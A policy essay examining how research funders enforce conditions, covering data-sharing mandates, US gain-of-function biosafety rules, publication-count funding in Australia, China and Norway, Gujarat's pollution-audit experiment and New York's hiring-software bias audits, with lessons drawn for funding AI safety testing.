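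Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) ran a larger test in *Many Researchers Were Not Compliant with Their Published Data Sharing Statement*. They looked at one month of papers from journals that require authors to state whether their data are available. In 1,792 papers, the authors said they were willing to share their data. When asked, about 14% replied and about 7% supplied data.

This is hollow compliance on a large scale, though not all of it is dishonest. Some authors will have changed jobs or missed the email. Others may have needed permission from patients or an ethics board, or may have been unwilling to spend a day tidying files for people they didn't know. Whatever the reason, readers still can't check the analysis.

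Researchers share data more often in journals that require it. *Mandated Data Archiving Greatly Improves Access to Research Data* (Vines, Andrew and colleagues, 2013) compared journals with no policy, journals that recommended posting data online, and journals that required it. To keep the comparison fair, it included only papers that had used the same genetic analysis. Recommending that researchers post their data made hardly any difference. Where journals required both posting and a statement in the paper saying where the data were, the odds of finding the data online were almost a thousand times higher than with no policy. An increase of that size would, for example, raise the share of papers with data online from 3% to 97%.

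The journals were not assigned their policies at random, and researchers who dislike sharing may avoid the strict ones. Still, a great many would have to do so to produce a difference this large. A required statement also makes a breach visible, since an editor can check the link to the data before accepting the paper, which she can't do when the statement says only "available on request".

A strict data-sharing rule is less effective when researchers don't have to share until after publication. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) tried to get the data from 37 randomised trials in *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, two medical journals with firm data-sharing policies (*Data Sharing and Reanalysis of Randomized Controlled Trials in Leading Biomedical Journals with a Full Data Sharing Policy*). They succeeded for 17, or 46%. They fully reproduced the main results of 14 of these, and the errors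 they found in two others did not change the conclusions. This is reassuring about those 17 trials but is little evidence about the other 20, whose researchers may have had more to worry about.

### Badges for open data

Some journals have tried a reward instead. In 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began printing a small badge on papers whose authors had posted their data. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of the journal's papers reporting open data rose from under 3% before the badges to 23% afterwards, and reached 39% in the first half of 2015. The share stayed low in the comparison journals, which had no badges.

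Kidwell and colleagues also checked the data and found that papers with a badge were more likely than papers without one to have data that were actually available, correct, usable and complete. So the increase was more than a change in what authors wrote. However, the badges may not explain all of it, because *Psychological Science* introduced other reporting rules at about the same time and its editors were campaigning for better methods. Authors who already liked open data also had good reason to send their papers there.

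A randomised trial at another journal avoids these problems but is too small to show whether badges increase data sharing. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020), in *Did Awarding Badges Increase Data Sharing in BMJ Open?*, emailed researchers about sharing the data from 160 papers and offered a randomly chosen half a badge for doing so. Two papers in each group ended up with shared data. The odds ratio was 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 9.0, so the badge could have cut the odds of sharing by nine tenths or multiplied them by nine.

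Almost nobody in either group of the trial shared data, so a badge that doubled the rate would still have left it very low. Medical data are often harder to release than psychological data, and an emailed offer is weaker encouragement than a journal-wide campaign. Badges probably help where researchers are already fairly willing to share and the work is easy. Winter describes a small study at the University of Calgary that is consistent with this. Librarians there considered badges for depositing papers and found that they might help if they were quick to apply, but that an easy-to-use repository mattered more.

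Most of this evidence concerns journals, which lose their leverage over authors once a paper is published. A funder that pays in instalments keeps some leverage for longer. NIH now requires most applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing data, and since October 2026 researchers have had to describe their progress on sharing in their regular reports to the agency. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH has also stopped requiring these plans for its career development awards. A progress report that contains only a paragraph about sharing will be as easy to write as a statement that data are "available on request". A programme officer would learn more from a working link to the files, and could withhold the next payment until the researcher provided one.

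### Biosafety as a condition of funding

Biosafety is the closest parallel to AI safety, because the worst outcome is an accident that harms people far from the laboratory. American rules on genetic engineering have depended on grants for nearly 50 years. According to NIH's (2026) summary of its current and proposed rules, a university with NIH support accepts the agency's guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA as a condition of its awards. It must register a biosafety committee with NIH, report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days, and report certain exposures immediately.

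Outsiders can request the incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Since June 2025 NIH has posted the membership of these committees, and it expects universities to publish the committees' minutes. The minutes resemble a public audit log, but they record committee discussions rather than what researchers did in the lab.

In August 2026 NIH proposed extending the rules to all known or potential biohazards, including ordinary disease-causing microbes. NIH also wants to reduce the administrative burden on low-risk work, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). Universities would submit a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years. The proposal was still under consideration in November.

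The fiercest arguments are about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a microbe in ways that may make it more dangerous, for example to learn how a virus could evolve. The Biden administration published a policy on this research in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, had complained that the policy would place substantial new burdens on researchers and review committees. Universities had prepared for it anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered that the policy be revised or replaced.

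His order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), tells agencies to put four terms in every life-science grant and contract:

- The recipient agrees that following the order is "material" to the government's decision to pay.
- The recipient certifies that it doesn't take part in certain dangerous research.
- The government may treat a violation by one grant recipient as a violation by that person's employer.
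- Violators may lose their current federal funding at once and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

The word "material" refers to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from someone who gets paid by making false statements. The act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. A laboratory technician who knows that her supervisor signed a false form therefore has a financial reason to report it. The schemes described so far don't offer insiders this reward.

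The third term could make a university watch its researchers more closely, since hundreds of them might lose their grants if one virologist broke the rules. But a penalty that large is hard to carry out. Browser makers took 21 months to fully stop trusting Symantec's certificates because a sudden ban would have hurt its customers, and an agency that barred a large medical school for five years would stop a lot of harmless research.

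### From pause to policy

The order was supposed to produce a new policy within 120 days, by early September 2025. Agencies stopped some work without waiting for it. According to the University of Maine, NIH announced in June 2025 that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspend support elsewhere, and told everyone it funds to review their own projects.

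The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, appeared more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one.

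Before applying for money, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project is or could be dangerous, and an official at her university certifies the application. If she says it could be, she and a university committee of at least five people assess its risks and benefits in writing. If an agency then wants to fund the project, the researcher and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, including changes to the experiments. A new government review body reads both documents and makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days.

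Anyone who finds during a project that the research may have become dangerous must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous. These are the right statements to check, because a researcher can avoid the whole process by making one.

A quarter is a high audit rate, but it may still not be enough. Suppose a virologist expects $500,000 from a forbidden project and another $2.5 million from other federal grants over five years. She would lose the $500,000 by answering honestly and all $3 million if she were caught lying. Counting only this money, she gains by lying if her chance of being caught is below one in six. If a quarter of statements are audited, auditors would have to recognise two thirds of the false ones they check to deter her. Her published papers, a colleague's lawsuit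 or a fear of prosecution would add to the deterrent, but the review body could also audit far fewer statements, since 25% is a ceiling.

It is too soon to judge how any of this works in practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that flagged projects would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements. Agencies had 90 days to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance, though another part of the policy allows 180. Harvard Medical School, in a list with entries up to 16 November, was still telling institutions to watch for the guidance.

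The clearest effect so far is on projects that the government stopped. Forty projects that NIH paused in 2025 were still on hold when *Science* covered the policy (translated in 虎嗅网 [Huxiu], 2026). A funder can therefore halt work by not paying for it, but this isn't evidence that laboratories handle microbes more carefully or that researchers wouldn't continue the same work with other money.

The policy requires annual reports on the projects reviewed and the recommendations made, but it doesn't require agencies to measure whether accidents become rarer. The incident reports that universities already file would be a poor measure by themselves, because the threat of losing grants could lead universities to hide accidents or to start reporting them properly. NIH's proposed rules would also change which incidents count, so simply comparing reports from before and after the change would be misleading.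 Evaluators would do better to inspect a random sample of laboratories before and after the change, including some that the rules don't cover.

### Vague rules and abandoned research

Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, is unhappy with the policy. He said the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases.

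Earlier American policies were based on lists of microbes. A list is easy to follow but misses anything its writers didn't anticipate. The new policy covers any biological agent, and an experiment is potentially dangerous if experts would expect a listed outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether an experiment meets that standard. As Gronvall pointed out, researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce.

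The penalties make the vagueness more harmful, because a researcher may lose her funding for failing to recognise that her work has unexpectedly become dangerous, as well as for lying about it. If she can't tell what the rules cover, her safest response is to avoid any research that might be covered, and some of that research is valuable. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness.

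The paused projects give this objection some support. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can usually be treated with antibiotics, so few scientists would expect it to start a sudden pandemic. Tuberculosis researchers often study drug resistance, which may be why officials flagged so many of their projects. Other paused projects examined antibodies against deadly viruses without using pathogens directly, according to the story 虎嗅网 translated.

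This list of projects that officials stopped doesn't show what researchers gave up out of fear. Measuring that would require counting grant applications in neighbouring fields before and after the order, and comparing the change with that in fields the rules don't cover. It would also matter how risky the abandoned work was, since the government wants researchers to avoid some of that work.

If a funder writing rules for AI let researchers describe an experiment and get a binding ruling on it within two weeks, they would have less reason to abandon work that might break the rules. The American review body could give such rulings, but its 90-day target is a long wait for a doctoral student.

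### Research without federal money

Funding conditions don't directly constrain people who don't need the funds. The government acknowledges this in the first footnote of its policy, which says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation. The policy's requirements therefore depend on who funds the work and where it happens.

| Research | What the 2026 policy demands |
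|---|---|
| Federally funded | No dangerous work, and outside review of potentially dangerous work |
| Privately funded, at an institution with federal life-science money | The institution must look for such work and report it to its main federal funder every year |
| At an institution with no federal money | Nothing compulsory, though ignoring the rules may affect its chances of getting federal money later |

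The middle row covers a good deal of research, since most American universities with serious biology departments take federal money. The 2025 order may go further. It makes recipients certify that they take no part in dangerous gain-of-function work "or other life-science research in foreign countries" that breaks the rules. The wording leaves unclear whether "in foreign countries" applies to both kinds of research or only the second. If it applies only to the second, a university could endanger its grants by allowing a privately funded project at home; otherwise, such a project would only have to be reported.

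A company funded only by investors falls in the last row. The White House gave officials 180 days, until November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy for research without federal funding and to draft any legislation the strategy required. The July 2026 policy provides only for a working group to explore the options. Until Congress acts, the strictest conditions apply to the laboratories the government already knows most about.

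The public will also learn less than the order promised. The order called for a public source of information about the research programmes and awards it covered, including private ones where the law allowed. Under the US Government policy, the review body will publish its recommendations once a year, but agencies will treat universities' reports on privately funded work as proprietary where appropriate.

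Funding rules can also reach some private laboratories through their suppliers. From July 2027, researchers with federal grants must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow national screening rules, and from October 2027 the same will apply to benchtop machines that make it. Auditors can check invoices for these purchases, which is much easier than auditing a judgement about risk. If suppliers screen every order rather than keep separate systems for federal customers, the checks will also cover companies that take no grants, though a company could still avoid them by using a supplier that doesn't screen. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be the firms that rent out computing power, which frontier companies and university teams both need.

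The policy has another gap that concerns AI directly. Federally funded researchers may still use computers to design new biological agents, or develop the software for doing so, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. A team could therefore use a federal grant to train a model that designs more transmissible viruses, and then publish the model, without breaking the ban.

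## Research funding tied to publication counts

A funder can pay researchers a little more for each extra paper or safety test, instead of withholding money from those who break a rule. Governments and universities have paid for papers this way since about 1990. Researchers clearly respond to the payments, but people who study this funding still disagree about whether it harmed the research.

### Australia's formula

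In the 1990s the Australian government set aside about 5% of universities' block grants for research and divided it among them by formula. At first the formula counted only the money a university had raised from outside sources. From 1995 it also counted postgraduate students and publications.

Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculated that an article earned a university about A$760 in 1996 and A$3,307 by 2002. The government divided the money for publications by the number of publications from all universities, counting a book as five articles. In 1996 it divided A$32.1 million among 42,259 of these units. An article in *Nature* earned the same as one in an obscure peer-reviewed journal. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the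 individuals who had "earned" it.

Butler divided the journals in a large scientific index into quarters by how often their papers were cited. She then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter. The universities began reporting their publications to the government in 1993.

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
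|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers rose no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO, which the formula did not cover, showed no similar turning point. This suggests that the growth did not come simply from the index adding more Australian journals, since that should have helped their researchers too.

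Auditors accepted any indexed journal without question, but universities had to prove that other journals were peer reviewed. Some of the growth in papers may therefore be work that researchers would previously have published outside the index, rather than new research.

### More papers or worse papers

Butler also argued that the quality of Australian research had suffered. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, she reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993.

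van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated her analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion. Australia's share of the world's papers had grown and the quality of its research had improved. If the funding affected quality at all, they wrote, the effect was positive. Critics also said that Butler had looked too early, before the policy could have had much effect. Her reply, as summarised by Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, was that universities had seen the policy coming and reacted in advance. She added that she had never equated low-impact journals with bad papers.

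Some of the disagreement is about whether to count the papers in top journals or measure their share of output. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers, 25 in each quarter of journals ranked by citations, and its output then grows at the rates in the last column of the table. It now publishes about 150 papers, including 32 in the most cited journals. That is seven more than before, but the share of its papers in those journals has dropped from 25% to 21%. Some Australians read Butler's figures as good news because the number of papers in top journals had risen. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, found similarly mixed results in Russian regions, where higher output tended to go with more citations per paper but a smaller share of papers in top journals.

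I don't think the fall in Australia's ranking is much evidence of the formula's effect. The decline began in 1988, seven years before the government paid for publications, and although universities may well have reacted early, that can hardly explain so long a gap. The critics' longer series has the opposite problem, because other changes had more time to improve Australian research. Butler's comparison with hospitals and CSIRO is better evidence that the payments, or the reporting that came with them, moved papers towards less-cited journals, though it doesn't show that the research got worse.

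In 1999 the responsible minister conceded that counting publications had probably increased their number at the expense of quality, and proposed to drop the count. The universities' association objected, and the government kept it. More than half of universities, especially small ones, were getting an above-average share of their formula money from publications.

### China's cash bonuses

Chinese universities paid researchers directly for publishing papers. The physics department at Nanjing University began around 1990 with $25 a paper, and others copied it. In *Publish or impoverish* (2017), Quan, Chen and Shu collected 168 bonus policies from 100 universities and found payments from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. In 2016 a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its first author an average of $43,783, about five times a professor's average annual salary. A paper in *PLOS One*, a large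 journal that is much easier to get into, earned $984.

Quan and colleagues did not test whether the bonuses increased output. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) came closer. It used submissions to *Science* from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009 to estimate how submissions changed after a country introduced one of three kinds of reward, controlling for research spending and worldwide trends.

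| Reward for publishing | Countries | Submissions to *Science* | Papers published in *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% |
| Promotion or salary | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |
| Money for the institution | Australia, Norway and four others | +24% | +21%, possibly by chance |

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors?* (2011) reported that cash had no effect on publication success, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that. The estimated effect was −2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 46% to a rise of about 78%. The acceptance rate for authors in countries that offered cash bonuses fell by about a third, but that result was no longer statistically significant once Franzoni and colleagues added more controls.

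The increase in submissions is clearer, but its cause is still uncertain. Franzoni and colleagues date China's bonuses from 2001, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences adopted them, but many universities were already paying them by then, and the data include only one earlier year. They acknowledge that they can't test for causality. Still, submitting a paper to *Science* takes little effort, and a small chance of winning several years' salary is an obvious reason to try. The journal's editors then have to read papers that have no real chance of acceptance.

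### The 2020 ban

In February 2020, two Chinese ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers and not to hire or promote people solely on the number they publish, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). Officials had criticised paper-counting for years with little effect. Then the pandemic began, and the public was furious that scientists had reported early findings about the coronavirus in foreign journals that local doctors were unlikely to read.

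In *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022) looked for effects over the next eighteen months and found little change. All 31 provincial-level governments responded, but 15 only forwarded the ministries' documents, and the other 16 issued their own without proposing another way to judge researchers. The ban covered only direct cash for individual papers. Shu and colleagues write that some universities got around it by giving each paper a score and converting the scores into salary at the end of the year. They cite the 2017 study of bonuses, which predates the ban, so it is unclear how many universities switched in response.

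Chinese researchers published a record 590,649 indexed papers in 2020, though they must have started many of them before the ban. Output has kept growing since. *The Securitization of Science* (2026), using another index, reports about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. (It calls this a 54% increase, but the totals imply 117%.) Over the same period, papers by authors based only in China went from being cited 15% less than the world average to about average.

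So the ban did not make Chinese researchers publish less. But research spending and promotion rules also affect output. Comparing universities that really stopped paying with those that found a substitute would be much more informative than looking at national totals, though nobody seems to have done this.

### Norway's weighted points

Norway designed its system to avoid what Butler had described in Australia. Committees of researchers sort journals and book publishers into two levels, and level 2 can include at most 20% of a field's publications. An article earns one point at level 1 and three at level 2, and the authors' institutions share the points. From 2006 the government used the points to distribute about 2% of the money for universities and colleges.

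The weights make it less profitable to split work into several papers. A team that could publish one strong paper at level 2 would have to split it into at least four level 1 papers to earn more.

Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator*, surveyed researchers and managers, visited four institutions and analysed publication records. Total publication points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012. Citation impact stayed about the same, and they found no sign that researchers were splitting their work into smaller papers. Research budgets also rose sharply over those years, which explains some of the growth but, in their view, not all of it.

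The number of researchers who published anything reportedly nearly tripled, while research staff grew by about 21%. These figures don't fit together well. If the number of publishing researchers tripled and their average points fell by only the 9% given in the evaluation, total points should have risen by about 170%. Perhaps the early records missed people who were already publishing. Other evidence in the evaluation also suggests that the effect was largest where people had published little before, since smaller institutions gained points at the expense of large universities.

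Money may not have been the main reason output rose. The points determined how a fixed sum was divided, so each point was worth less as the total number of points grew, yet output kept rising steadily. Managers had also begun to compare individual researchers by their points and set them targets, although the system's designers had warned that the points were unsuitable for judging individuals.

Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, concluded that Norway had avoided Australia's shift towards low-impact journals. All three had worked on the official evaluation, so this is not independent confirmation. A published reply, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argued that the study's own evidence contradicted the claim that Norway's model worked better. The comparison also depends on Butler's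 account of Australia, which is disputed. The evidence that Norway's citation impact held steady is stronger than the evidence that the weights were the reason.

Researchers complained that sharing points penalised collaboration, so Norway changed the calculation. *The new Norwegian incentive system for publication* (2016) then showed that an institution could gain points by adding authors to a paper. From 2025 the government stopped using the points to fund universities but kept them for hospitals and research institutes, according to Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024). Universities still have to report their publications, so it should be possible to see how their output and the quality of their reports change now that the points don't affect their funding.

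### Four ways to raise a count

Paying for papers probably produces more of them, and Norway's steady citation impact suggests that the extra papers were not much worse. It is less clear whether researchers did more research or wrote up more of what they had already done. Germany and Spain's gains in *Science* are better evidence of more research, since it is hard to get a paper published there by padding, but they come from only two countries.

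Researchers who are rewarded for each publication can split their work into smaller papers. For example, a professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal between 2004 and 2009, which Quan and colleagues put at more than one a week. Most reported new crystal structures, and he collected over half of all the bonuses his university paid. The evidence that this is common is weak, and Aagaard and colleagues looked for it in Norway without finding it.

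The evidence is strongest that researchers shift to easier publishing targets. It includes Butler's table and Purnell's finding that Indonesian researchers moved heavily to conference papers, which are usually quicker and easier to publish than journal articles. Government guidelines from 2012 and 2014 had encouraged publication in international indexes without distinguishing between the two formats. No other country in South-East Asia showed the same shift, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation.

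Chinese researchers have bought ghostwritten papers and faked peer reviews, but it is hard to tell how much of this publication bonuses caused. Shu and colleagues report that China accounted for 24% of the world's retracted papers in 2020. They put its share of all papers at almost a quarter, so its retractions that year were roughly proportional to its output. Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) compared retracted papers with others from the same journals and found retractions more likely in countries that pay cash for publications. Such countries differ in many other ways, so this finding is suggestive at best.

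Researchers can also share credit more widely without producing more work. *Using Bibliometrics to Detect Unconventional Authorship Practices* (2024) describes 16 universities whose published output rose by 266% in four years, compared with 10% in a control group. The universities probably did not do nearly four times as much research.

### Paying by the test or the log entry

None of these researchers studied payments for AI safety work, so what follows is inference. A funder that paid for each safety test in a public log should expect a lot of easy tests. In the report's worked example, 400 prompts cost $40,000 to run, or $100 each. Suppose the funder pays $50 for every logged test, and the team can reword an old prompt and run it for $2. The team loses $50 on each new prompt and makes $48 on each reworded one. The log could grow to thousands of accurate entries from which a reader would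 learn almost nothing new about the model.

Paying only for tests that the model passes would be worse than paying for every test, because the team would have a reason to choose prompts the model already refuses and to leave its failures out of the log. Paying for every test removes that reason, but the team could still be paid for running reworded versions of the same prompt.

The funder could copy Norway by having experts grade the tests and paying more for the hard ones. The grading itself might take few resources. Norway's expert committees used 1.2% of the resources spent on the points system, while reporting used 96.4%, according to *Kvalitet i vitenskapelig publisering* (2024), a report by the national publication committee (Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget). But the experts would have to regrade the tests constantly, because a prompt that is hard for this year's models may be trivial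 for next year's, whereas a good journal usually stays good for decades. Many Norwegian researchers already found the grading of journals opaque.

I would rather the funder specified the set of tests in the grant and paid for the whole set, with nothing extra for additional tests. Paying by count might still help with teams that log nothing, since Norway's publication points seem to have had the most effect on people who had hardly published. A small payment for a team's first complete set of results would give it a reason to start logging without rewarding it for filing more.

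## Who pays the auditor: factories in Gujarat and hiring software in New York

A funder that pays for a fixed set of safety tests still needs someone to check the results, and someone has to pay that auditor. In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. This gives auditors a conflict of interest, because they may lose a client if they report too many problems. Economists tested a way to remove that conflict in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under New York City's law on hiring software, employers choose and pay their auditors and largely decide whether they need an audit.

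### Factories that chose their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit a factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to study this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

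The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to be technically qualified and recertified every two years, and an audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and a factory that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

But the factory hired and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required samples. Auditors and factory owners said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up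 on them, but they lost.

The false readings tended to fall just under the legal limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% were over it. When independent teams measured the same chimneys, only 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit. The independent teams also found more very low readings. Some auditors were apparently writing down a number just under the limit whatever the factory emitted, which made a few clean factories look dirtier than they were.

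### Four changes at once

The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered all 473 factories that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues had randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory got.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
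- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how well the readings matched the colleges' measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system. This made it possible to compare honesty in the two groups.

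| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| When colleges re-measured | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, a figure that combines several of the study's estimates. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit.

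In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firms reported more violations at the factories where the pool paid them. So the result can't be explained by more honest auditors volunteering for the new system.

However, the reform did not get more factories to submit audits. Each year, roughly 30% submitted none, with no clear difference between the groups. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the factories that did not submit audits included especially dirty ones.

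### Less pollution at the worst factories

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at factories in both groups, including those that had filed nothing. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

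A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because these factories had a record of violations and their other samples were dirty too.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. How the regulator punished violations probably explains why pollution fell without more factories meeting the standard. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. A moderately dirty factory therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and the factories that cleaned up were mostly the ones that risked being shut down.

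This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the schemes described so far, but the experiment covered only one heavily industrial part of India over two years. If it had run longer, the engineering colleges might have started colluding with auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits, but those figures depend on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does.

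### Why the four changes are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and had too few factories to test each one alone. They also expected some parts to fail without the others. If factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor gains by being known as lenient, even if someone re-measures a few readings. If nobody re-measures, an auditor can take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Random assignment would help little if the fee were too low to pay for the samples.

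The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, while reports from the other group stayed flat. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed for only one of the groups at that time.

The bonus alone, though, was too small to cover the extra cost of an honest audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a factory and taking and analysing real samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the results, while the gap between the best and worst pay was only 17,500 rupees. Many auditors were probably also worried about losing their certification or being dropped from the scheme, which the re-measurements made more likely. In the first year, before there was any bonus, auditors in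 the new system already reported higher pollution than the others.

### New York's bias audits

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city passed the law in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

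The auditor calculates impact ratios. If the software recommends 50 of every 100 male applicants and 35 of every 100 female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

The law's supporters hoped that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would then buy fairer ones. This can happen only if applicants can find the audits.

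For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits in the autumn of 2023, searching the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. The study found audits from 18 employers, counting two audits that employers supplied when asked, and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only 19 published audits linked to the law in the law's first six months.

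### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The figures don't show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software's score is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. Each employer assesses that weight itself, and outsiders can't see how.

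An employer without a published audit may therefore have no such tool, have decided that its tool is exempt, be waiting for an auditor, or have hidden its report. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. If 10% of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law, 18 audits would mean that nearly half of those employers had published one. If 60% did, the share would be about 8%.

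The researchers asked the employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. That is a change in conduct, but it doesn't show that the company's hiring became fairer.

The audits that did appear were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then chose not to publish the audit. One employer in the sample had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8.

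An employer that tests its hiring tool honestly and gets a bad result has a sound financial reason not to publish it. The city can fine the employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but posting a bad ratio on its own website could help someone sue it for discrimination, which may cost far more. Drug companies had a similar incentive not to report failed trials before registries existed. A trial registry at least records that a trial began, but New York has no central list of audits or of the tools that need them.

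### The comptroller's review

When the Cornell study came out, the city department could act only on complaints, and the study reported no known complaints. An applicant has little basis to complain if nobody has told her that software screened her application.

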